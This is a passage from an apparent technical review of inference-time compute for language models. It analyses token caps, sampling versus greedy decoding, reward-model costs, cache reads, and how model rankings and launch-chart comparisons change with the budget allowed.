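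Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.5B model often needed more than 1,024 tokens on MATH-500, and say that limited computing resources prevented a higher cap. The cap mattered much less for Qwen2.5-7B, whose greedy answers averaged 571 tokens. As a result, the 7B model scores 41 points higher than the 1.5B model in their tables. DeepSeek's figure for the 1.5B model is 13 points above the 7B model's score.

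The low cap may also explain why greedy decoding scored higher than sampling. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the same 1.5B model scored about 15 points higher with sampling, because many greedy answers fell into repetition loops. When most answers are cut off at 1,024 tokens, escaping a loop after that point does not help.

Best-of-20 generated almost 20 times as many tokens per MATH-500 question as the cap allowed for one answer. For this model, using those tokens on a single long answer would very probably have worked better.

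### Do the differences exceed the noise?

Li and colleagues give one accuracy per setting and no error bars, which is still common. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), which uses the same 1,319 GSM8K questions and 500 MATH-500 problems, states that its results come from single runs without confidence intervals.

The 1.5B model's largest gap, 4.6 points, is on MATH-500, where greedy decoding solved 149 problems and best-of-20 solved 126. Both methods used the same questions. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.4 to 0.5, about what Bay and Yearick measured for other small models, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 to 2.2 points, and chance would produce a gap this large about 2% to 4% of the time. With separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the gap would be 1.6 standard errors.

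If the claim covers only these 500 problems, the greedy score is essentially fixed and one sampled run has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap is about three standard errors. Greedy decoding very likely does better than perplexity-based best-of-20 on these problems under this cap, and probably on similar ones.

KAPPA's advantage over full best-of-N is less certain. Li and colleagues describe a consistent improvement of 1% to 2% on the 1.5B model, and the differences in the table range from 0.3 to 2.6 points. No single difference is convincing. At N = 20 on MATH-500, KAPPA solves nine more problems, a difference of less than one standard error. Averaged over the three values of N, KAPPA leads by 2.0 points on MATH-500, with a standard error of about 1.2, and by 1.0 point on GSM8K, with a standard error of about 0.7. Both averages favor KAPPA, but they are weak evidence.

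The paper's introduction highlights KAPPA's 72.2% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. KAPPA solved seven more problems than greedy decoding, a difference well within the noise. The best candidate for a real gain from extra branches in either table is best-of-20 on GSM8K, which solved about 17 more questions than greedy decoding but used 26 times as many tokens.

### What the memory and time figures include

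At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the 1.5B model take about 3 GB and those of the 7B model about 14 GB. The paper reports peak memory with greedy decoding of 1.6 to 2.0 GB for the 1.5B model and 6.6 to 6.8 GB for the 7B model, so these figures can't include the complete 16-bit weights. Li and colleagues may have compressed the weights, spread the model over several GPUs and measured only one, or subtracted part of the memory, but the paper doesn't mention doing any of these.

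On MATH-500 with the 1.5B model, peak memory is 8.3 times that of greedy decoding for best-of-20 and 3.3 times for KAPPA. If the reported figures exclude the model's weights, adding 3 GB to each lowers these ratios to 3.9 and 1.9.

The KV cache can't explain why memory grows with N either. Going from 10 to 20 branches on MATH-500 added 6.0 GB, or 0.6 GB per branch. At 29 kB per token, the cache of a 1,024-token branch takes only 0.03 GB.

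Memory probably grew because the program kept the model's score for every word in its vocabulary at every step, to compute perplexity at the end. The vocabulary has about 152,000 entries, so at four bytes per score, 1,024 steps take 0.62 GB per branch, almost exactly the observed growth. The program could instead add up log-probabilities as it goes, which takes a single number per branch. The caches of all 20 branches would then need about 0.6 GB, and most of the memory KAPPA appears to save would never have been in use.

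The times are even harder to interpret. With the 1.5B model on MATH-500, one greedy answer took 37.1 seconds, best-of-5 took 24.6, and best-of-20 took 14.5. Generating 20 branches can't be faster than generating one on the same hardware with the same software. Li and colleagues varied the number of GPUs with N, which may explain some of the difference, so the times can't be used to rank the methods.

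## Many samples, longer reasoning or a larger model at equal cost

With a fixed amount of computation for each question, a user can draw many answers from a small model, let it write one long answer, or run a larger model once. Studies reach different conclusions about which works best, largely because they measure the resources used differently. The best-known results in favour of small models omit the reward model, the time spent reading the cache, or both from their totals.

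### When the saving includes training

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 500 MATH problems to compare PaLM 2-S*, a Google model of undisclosed size, with a model about 14 times larger. The larger model gave one greedy answer per problem. The smaller model either searched for a solution with the help of a process reward model or, after fine-tuning for the purpose, wrote a series of revised answers. Snell and colleagues chose the best setting for each of five difficulty levels.

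They measured cost in arithmetic operations and included training, at about six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each generated token. A model with M times as many parameters therefore costs M times as much to train and to run. If the smaller model spends the whole difference on inference, it can generate

$$k = M+\frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times as many tokens as the larger one. R is the number of tokens the larger model generates in use, divided by the number of training tokens. With M = 14, k is 258 for R = 0.16, 63 for R = 0.79 and 16 for R = 22, the three values in the study.

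When R was small, extra samples generally beat the larger model, except on the hardest problems. At R = 22, they kept their advantage only on easy problems. Someone who downloads a finished model saves nothing on training, so k is 14, close to its value at R = 22, where the larger model did better on harder problems. The result most favourable to small models applies to developers deciding what to train.

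The compute formula leaves out the reward model and the 2,048 samples per question that Snell and colleagues used to estimate difficulty. They report that choosing the method by difficulty can match best-of-256 with 64 samples, but estimating difficulty took eight times as many samples as best-of-256. For the comparison with the larger model, they used the answer key to set the difficulty levels.

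### A 7B generator with a 34B scorer

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, counted only the operations used for inference. They fine-tuned two Llemma models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, and used best-of-N or a weighted vote to choose among each model's answers to MATH-500 and GSM8K problems. The 7B model needed about half as many operations as the 34B model to reach similar accuracy.

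The published operation counts don't appear to include the 34-billion-parameter reward model that scored answers from both the 7B and 34B models. On MATH-500, 256 answers from the 7B model took 10.0 × 10¹⁴ operations and 64 answers from the 34B model took 12.1 × 10¹⁴. At two operations per parameter per token, both totals correspond to about 280 tokens per answer, so generating the answers accounts for all the operations counted.

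If the reward model reads every token once, it multiplies the 7B model's total operations by 41/7, or 5.9, and doubles the 34B model's. The 7B setup then needs about 1.5 times as many operations as the 34B setup, instead of half as many.

Wu and colleagues' search method, REBASE, holds up better. After each step, it divides the available branches among the unfinished solutions according to their rewards:

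$$W_j=\text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right)$$

Here B is the number of branches left, R_j is the reward of solution j, and T controls how strongly the search favours high rewards. With 16 branches, rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and T = 0.2, the better solution gets 14 continuations and the other gets 2. On MATH-500, REBASE with 32 branches raised the 7B model's accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 45.5% for a weighted vote over 256 ordinary samples, and used about a seventh of the operations. Both methods use the same scorer, so counting its operations should leave this saving roughly unchanged.

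Even when cost means arithmetic alone, the study doesn't favour very small models at every budget. For Pythia models on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues fitted the best model size P to a budget of C operations:

$$\log_{10} C = 1.19\,\log_{10} P + 2.03$$

The number of operations is roughly proportional to model size P times the number of tokens, so the best number of tokens grows only as P to the power 0.19. When the compute budget doubles, the best model is 79% larger but generates only 12% more tokens.

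### The claim that 1B beats 405B

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with a budget of N = 512, while Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored 71.4% with one greedy answer per problem. The difference is four problems, well within the noise. On AIME 2024, the 1B model solved three problems and the 405B model solved seven. The 1B model had solved five with a smaller budget.

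Liu and colleagues also used other models to get the 1B model's results. They combined best-of-N or search with process reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and they used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to extract the 1B model's final answers because some lacked the required box. The paper gives no operation count for this setup.

It does give one for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which beat the 405B model on both benchmarks. The 3B model used 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations for inference and the 405B model used 4.25 × 10¹⁷. The paper gives no operation count for a reward model. If the 3B figure covers only generation, adding even a 1.5B reward model would put the 3B total 8% above the 405B total. A 7B reward model would make it 2.4 times the 405B total, and a 72B one 18 times.

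Liu and colleagues' own results for majority voting show how much of the improvement depends on the scorer. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | One greedy answer | Majority vote | Best method with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
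| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

A vote among the 1B model's answers was less accurate than a single answer from the 3B model. The same was true of Qwen's 0.5B and 1.5B models. In both pairs, the larger model has about three times as many parameters, so the smaller one can generate only about three answers to vote on with the same amount of computation.

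Voting is more competitive when the models differ more in size. Qwen2.5-7B with voting came within 0.2 points of the 72B model answering once. The 7B model can generate about ten answers with the arithmetic the 72B model uses for one, but the vote probably used many more than ten, since most of the experiments went up to 256 answers.

The Qwen models' scores are much closer together in the last column than in the first, as one would expect if the reward model supplied a good part of the mathematical ability. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% with a 72B reward model and 88.0% with a 7B one.

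### Results once cache reads count

Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters using their cost model, which counts both arithmetic and the time spent reading the cache. In one experiment, they had each model answer each AIME 2024 problem once and varied the token cap. In another, they kept the cap at 32,768 tokens and varied the number of answers.

One study found that when it counted only arithmetic, every model size was the best choice over some range of budgets. When it also counted cache reads, the 14B model did better than smaller ones over most of the range, and reaching the same accuracy took as little as a third of the resources needed under a plan based on arithmetic alone. Below 14B, extra resources were better spent on a larger model than on longer answers or more answers. At 14B and above, generating more answers became worthwhile. Results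 were similar on AIME 2025 and on programming problems. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) also argues that the setup with the least arithmetic isn't necessarily the best for a real system.

The 14B model's advantage is less clear below 40% accuracy. According to the main text, it is still better than the 4B and 8B models in this range, but according to the appendix, the 4B and 14B models alternate in the lead until accuracy passes 40%.

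The threshold also depends on model design. For the distilled DeepSeek models it was about 7B, because the 14B version has twice the parameters of the 7B version but uses 3.4 times as much cache per token. Small models are therefore not always inefficient.

The experiment with repeated answers measured coverage, which assumes an oracle that selects a correct answer whenever one is sampled, so its results are upper bounds on accuracy with a real selector. This probably favours small models, because coverage counts a problem as solved even when correct answers are too rare to win a vote. The single-answer experiment needed no selector and led to the same conclusion.

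*Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports majority-vote results that support the same conclusion. With 64 votes on AIME 2024, Qwen3-0.6B scored 21.4% and Qwen3-1.7B scored 72.5%. Both models generated about a million tokens per question and have the same cache size per token, so they probably spent a similar amount of time reading the cache. The larger model needs more arithmetic, but this takes a small part of the total time at such lengths. Among the distilled DeepSeek models described earlier, the 1.5B model scored 52.7% with 64 votes, below the 7B model's single-try accuracy of 55.5%.

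### A comparison in which the winner changes

Suppose a user's budget for each question covers either 8,000 tokens from Qwen3-14B or a longer answer from Qwen3-4B. With either model, half of the questions take 7,000 tokens to answer and the other half take 15,000. Finished answers are right 80% of the time with the 14B model and 70% with the 4B model, and unfinished answers are wrong.

These accuracies and lengths are invented, but the costs follow from the models' published designs. Both models have eight key-value heads of size 128, with 40 layers in the 14B model and 36 in the 4B model. The cost calculation ignores the question because it is short, and uses two bytes for each number in the weights and cache.

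| What counts as cost | Tokens for 14B | Tokens for 4B | 14B accuracy | 4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8,000 | 18,600 | 40% | 70% |
| Cache reads | 8,000 | 8,400 | 40% | 35% |
| Cache and weight reads, one answer at a time | 8,000 | 23,500 | 40% | 70% |

If both models are allowed the same amount of arithmetic, the 4B model can finish every answer and scores much higher. If they are instead allowed the same amount of cache reads, the 4B model gets only 400 tokens more than the 14B model, because its cache per token is nearly as large. Both models then finish only the shorter answers, and the 14B model gets more of them right.

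The middle row better describes a busy server. The last row is closer to a single user on a home computer, where the program must reread all the weights for every token. The 14B model has 3.5 times as many weights, so the 4B model comes out ahead again. Sadhukhan and colleagues say their findings may not fully apply to local use.

### Sparse attention and a smaller cache

Reading less of the cache makes small models more competitive, because cache reads are the part of the cost on which they save least. In the example, a 15,000-token answer from the 14B model takes 2.75 times as much arithmetic as one from the 4B model, but only 1.14 times as much when cache reads are included at the B200's rate. If each step reads at most 1,024 earlier tokens, the ratio rises to 1.32, and with a limit of 256 tokens it rises to 1.76. (These ratios leave out the work of finding the relevant tokens.)

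In Sadhukhan and colleagues' tests, sparse attention made the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models the best choice over a wider range of budgets. For Qwen3-8B with repeated sampling, the best use of a doubled budget was to generate 1.74 times as many tokens and read 1.18 times as much of the cache at each step. These results rely on the hindsight settings mentioned earlier and on an ideal method that finds the most relevant tokens with no overhead, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

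Cache compression has a similar effect, but the smallest models may lose more accuracy. Łańcucki and colleagues compressed the cache of two distilled DeepSeek models to an eighth of its size and kept the cap at 32,768 tokens. The 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 80.0%, and the 7B model's from 94.0% to 93.0%. When they compressed the cache to a quarter, the 1.5B model lost only 0.8 points. When they used the savings to generate more tokens, the best setups for most tasks had both longer answers and more branches.

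### One long answer or several short ones

With a single model, a user can divide a fixed number of tokens between longer reasoning and more answers. Several separate answers need fewer cache reads than one long answer with the same total number of tokens, and they can be generated at the same time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that longer reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model used tokens more efficiently on MATH-500 than majority voting, but voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

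Longer reasoning lowers accuracy when it continues well beyond the point where the model would have stopped. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each time a model tried to end its reasoning, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait". In one example, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. They saw the same rise and fall on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

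With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a majority vote over separate answers was up to 22% more accurate than forced reasoning. But forced reasoning is a weak baseline, since in the example above, stopping at 1,100 tokens was 17 points more accurate than continuing to 16,000, without any vote. Much of the advantage of voting may therefore come from not forcing the model to extend each answer.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simple model in which answers are points on a line, spread around an average that lies a distance d from the best answer. If s is the variance of the answers plus that of the reward curve, the expected reward is

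$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\,e^{-d^2/(2s)}$$

This is highest at s = d². Some extra spread helps a model whose typical answer is wrong, because more of its answers land near the right one, but with too much spread, fewer do. In line with this, the 1.5B model's answers became more varied as Ghosal and colleagues added more "Wait"s. They conclude that the early improvement is an illusion, but that doesn't follow, because someone who gets one answer per question benefits from higher average accuracy whatever causes it.

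Longer reasoning works better than more branches when a short length limit would cut answers off, as it probably did for many of the 1.5B model's answers in the KAPPA test. Sampling more branches doesn't help on a problem if the model never finishes it within the limit.

Training a model for long reasoning can also raise accuracy more than search does. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 using search guided by a 72B reward model, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 63.3% with a single answer and no reward model.

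When the token budget is too small for full reasoning, skipping the reasoning stage can be better than interrupting it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) inserts a short sentence saying that the thinking is finished, so the model goes straight to its written solution. With such a budget, this was more accurate than letting the model think until the limit and then forcing an answer.

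### Revising an answer or starting again

A model can also use extra tokens to answer again after seeing its earlier answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a majority vote among separate answers. The vote did better on AIME 2025 for two 14-billion-parameter models, and separate answers also did better on programming problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Taking a vote among the successive answers didn't close the gap on AIME.

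Gu and colleagues think the main reason is that a model explores less once it has been given an earlier answer. Successive answers from Qwen3-8B and the distilled 7B model were more similar in meaning than answers generated separately. In one case, Qwen3-14B repeated a faulty argument almost word for word and gave the same wrong answer. However, the comparison matched the number of answers, not the number of tokens. The models tended to reason more briefly when given an earlier answer, so part of the gap may come from using less computation.

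Snell and colleagues found the opposite with a model fine-tuned to revise its own mistakes. Its successive answers did slightly better than separate ones. Easy questions benefited most from revision alone, and harder ones from several separate chains of revisions. The model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so it needed a vote or a verifier to choose among its attempts. Revision therefore seems to work when a model has learned to do it and its first attempt is nearly right.

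The best way to split a token budget between more branches and longer ones has to be found by testing. Zheng and colleagues stored 128 answers per problem, recorded what each model would have answered after every 500 tokens, and used these records to simulate different splits. With Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2024, accuracy varied substantially between splits with the same total number of tokens, and neither adding branches nor lengthening them always helped.

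On average, the answer that won the final vote first took the lead when the longest branch was 31% complete. Zheng and colleagues' method therefore stops all branches once the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks, and drops any branch whose answer repeatedly differs from it. Averaged over three competitions, Qwen3-0.6B scored 23.3% with this method and 22.8% with a full vote over 64 answers. The method used 22% fewer tokens than the full vote, and its longest branch was 36% shorter.

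Some of the budget can instead go to a final round of reasoning about the answers. In *HeavySkill* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes 16 separate answers, and a model then reads them and reasons further. This was more accurate than a majority vote. When more than half of the 16 answers were right, the final answer was right over 98% of the time. The extra round also recovered some right answers that only a minority of the 16 had reached.

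In a comparison at equal compute, the vote should get enough extra branches to match the tokens used in that last round. Those branches would add little once the vote's answer has stopped changing, so the extra round may well be a better use of the tokens. But if a larger model does the final reasoning, it acts as a selector, and its computation should also count toward the budget.

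## How scores and rankings change with the budget allowed

Comparing models at an equal budget shows only which one scores highest at that budget. With a different token cap, another model can score highest on the same questions, by a margin far larger than chance would produce.

### Four models at seven token caps

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Only one, Llama-3.1-8B, is small. Each model gave one greedy answer per question at each of seven token caps from 64 to 4,096, and answers cut off by the cap counted as wrong. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

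| Model | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7 | 79.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.4 | 76.3 | 77.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3-32B by 34 points at the lowest token cap and trailed it by more than 24 points at the highest. Qwen3-32B writes a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, so 256 tokens were rarely enough for it to reach an answer.

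On MATH-500, Llama-3.3-70B led at every cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B was 3.7 points ahead at 4,096, but that lead isn't statistically significant. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model came first at 256 and 512 tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B overtook it at 1,024.

The small model's lead on GPQA at 512 tokens, 21.2% to 13.6%, is easy to misread. Guedes de Souza and Panisson checked it with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. If b and c are the two counts, then

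$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The reported test statistic of 4.56 fits 29 questions that only the 8B model got right and 14 that only the 70B model did. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the 8B model's lead is probably real. But both models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, because so many of their answers were incomplete. The 8B model probably led because its answers were shorter, so its lead is only weak evidence that it knows more science.

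### Unfinished answers

When unfinished answers count as wrong, accuracy at cap c is the share of answers that the model finishes, F, multiplied by the accuracy of those finished answers, A:

$$\text{accuracy}(c)=F(c)\times A(c)$$

A less accurate model can therefore score higher than a more accurate one if it finishes enough more answers. At 4,096 tokens, all four models finished nearly every GSM8K question, and Qwen3-32B was 1.37 times as accurate as Llama-3.1-8B. If A stayed the same at lower caps, Llama would outscore Qwen at any cap where it finished more than 1.37 times as many answers. But A changes somewhat, because models tend to finish the easy questions first.

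Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the four models on only the questions that all of them finished. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B led on the full set with 71.0%, but Qwen3-32B led on the shared finished questions with 86.7%. The first result is more relevant to someone who has to work within 4,096 tokens. The second removes the effect of the cap, but it covers questions that are probably easier than average. At low caps, too few questions remain for this comparison, so the study doesn't show that rankings reverse among finished answers.

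Verma measured the effect of the cap on a small model, using Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with greedy decoding and its thinking mode off.

| Token cap | Accuracy | Answers that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The first score is one correct answer out of 1,319. Under Verma's grading, an answer that reaches the cap can still be correct. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of answers ended on their own but 51.55% were correct, so in more than a tenth of all cases the model had already given the right number and was still writing when it reached the cap.

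In a second run, accuracy was 93.25% with a cap of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 4,096. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 lengthened the average answer from 290 to 293 tokens, so a high cap adds few tokens if most answers end on their own.

The right token cap depends on both the model's settings and the benchmark. With thinking mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% because it used all 256 tokens for reasoning before reaching an answer. A cap of 1,024 tokens is plenty for this model on GSM8K with thinking off, but it probably cut off most of the distilled 1.5B model's MATH-500 answers in the KAPPA test.

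### Finished answers that the grader misreads

Verma also graded one stored set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the answer gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after the marker "####" gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation and gave 54.59%.

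Answer format may have affected the rankings above, because Guedes de Souza and Panisson accepted only a number after "####". Both Llama models levelled off well below 80% on GSM8K although they finished almost every answer, so some of their missing points may come from answers in the wrong format. The three scoring rules gave scores up to 36 points apart on identical text. GPT-OSS-20B led Llama-3.3-70B by only 17 points at 4,096 tokens, so a difference in formatting could account for much of that lead.

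### When a larger cap appears to make answers worse

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also measured the share of questions that a model got right at one cap and wrong at a higher one. It ranged from 3.6% for GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K to 25.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA. When they ignored unfinished answers, the GPQA figure fell to 19.1%. They attribute these changes to overthinking, in which additional tokens lead a model away from a correct answer.

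Their setup makes that explanation unlikely. The prompts don't mention the cap, so the model cannot adjust to it. With repeatable greedy decoding, an answer that ends after 300 tokens is the same text under a cap of 512 or 4,096, and raising the cap can never lower accuracy. Yet Llama-3.1-8B answered about 22 fewer GSM8K questions correctly with a cap of 4,096 tokens than with 1,024. Something other than the cap must have differed between the runs.

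The most likely cause is how the models were served. Guedes de Souza and Panisson list three providers for Llama-3.1-8B, and providers can use different software and numerical precision. Verma found that changing one component of the serving software, the attention backend, altered the text of 39% to 55% of answers. Verma also cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one distilled reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs.

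The number of providers can't fully explain these changes, because Llama-3.3-70B came from a single provider and still had 297 cases in which a complete right answer became a complete wrong one at a higher cap, compared with 712 for Llama-3.1-8B. But even one provider may process the same request in different batches, which can change a close choice between two tokens. Noise would also explain why at most 14% of the affected questions were the same for two or more models.

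Verma's results, all from one serving program, look much closer to what greedy decoding should produce. Raising Qwen3-8B's cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answer wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed 7 of 1,319 final answers, only one of them from right to wrong. A higher cap only lets unfinished answers continue, whereas the "Wait" experiments forced models to continue, which can make them overthink.

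### The Grok 3 launch charts

Testing models with different procedures can also reverse their ranking, even when every answer is complete. In February 2025, the AI company xAI announced two reasoning models, Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% for Grok 3 on AIME 2025, labeled "cons@64", a majority vote over 64 answers. It then reports 95.8% for Grok 3 mini on AIME 2024 without such a label.

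The Grok 3 launch chart showed the scores from these votes beside competitors' single-try scores. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* lists the AIME 2025 figures, including one that MathArena measured for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

| Model | Single try | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not given |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
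| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

Ranking the models by their single-try scores reverses the order given by their highest listed scores. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and might well have raised o3-mini-high's too, so the chart can't show which model would have scored highest with 64 votes each. People at OpenAI objected to the comparison.

Grok 3 mini's 90.8% must be an average over several votes, because one vote on each of 30 problems can't produce that score.

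OpenAI had reported 64-answer votes the year before. In the charts in its *Learning to reason with LLMs*, solid bars show single-try accuracy and a shaded region shows accuracy under the vote, so readers could compare o1 with GPT-4o under the same procedure.

Labels showing how scores were obtained have become more common since then. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with one try and 100% with a vote over eight, both with access to a Python interpreter. It warns against comparing these scores with those of models without tools. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it gave the multi-agent version its own name, Grok 4 Heavy. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports scores on Humanity's Last Exam of 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% for Heavy.

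Another remedy is to leave out developers' own numbers. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* used only independent evaluations of competition math, on which Grok 4 scored 88%, a small improvement over the previous best models' 85%.

Some tables still mix scores from different budgets. xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 gives competitors "the best of self-reported or publicly available results", according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest*. This favors the competitors, but it can put scores from very different budgets in one row.

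Readers often can't tell what budget a model was allowed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, searched 61 model cards, papers, leaderboards and similar sources for the limits used. They found no stated token limit in 42 of them and no stated time limit in 47. In 34, they couldn't find how many separate attempts a model made at each task.

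### Frontier models with millions of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured how much these limits matter. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. In total, the study covers 12 models, but no benchmark includes all of them. The limits ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks and were 50 and 100 million on the other two.

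A model could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the attempts, the software reported whether each submission was right. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. When the text grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.

An attempt counted as successful once the model submitted a correct answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one, so these scores are a form of coverage. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

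The next table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above its usual range. The last column gives the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in tokens, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
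| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain mostly reflects a small increase in the limit. Per tenfold increase, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times the usual limit made almost no difference. (The usual limits for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam count only output tokens, while the tested limits also count input, so the true increases are somewhat smaller.)

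The measured gain from a larger budget depends just as much on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows gains of about 1 point or less because it starts from the highest published limits. For SWE-Bench Pro, published limits range from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens.

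### Why the gains vary so much between models

The ± values appear to be standard deviations across the six models. A gain can't be negative, because a correct submission still counts when the limit rises. The standard deviation is about as large as the average gain, so some models must have gained very little and others 20 points or more.

Part of this spread is between older and newer models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most newer ones kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved more of the hard tasks and solved them more consistently, but didn't always need fewer tokens.

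Part of the average gain of 11.7 points may be chance, since the FrontierMath set has only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points. If the ± value is a standard deviation, the standard error of the average gain is about 4.5 points. It is therefore fairly certain that the average gain is above zero, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Feedback, and one deep run against ten shallow ones

The next table shows how many points models gained by resubmitting, without and with feedback on whether an answer was right. The last two columns compare one attempt with the full token limit to ten separate attempts with a tenth of it each.

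| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | One deep attempt | Ten shallow attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on final success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another, and most of the gain required 12 or 13 submissions. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions because a model could have tried every option.

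The ten shallow attempts count as a success if any of them succeeds, so their advantage is again a gain in coverage. They may also use more computation, because the comparison equalises the tokens allowed but not the tokens used. Without feedback, 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and all attempts on HealthBench ended well before the model ran out of tokens, because it kept submitting the same answer. Ten attempts that stop this way can use nearly ten times as many tokens as one.

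Grading errors also make HealthBench's 28-point gain less reliable. Another language model grades the answers, and in a check, 17% of submissions scored more than 0.2 too high on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. One high score among ten attempts is enough to count as a success, so these errors don't cancel out, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do because about as many scores were too low. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because its grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

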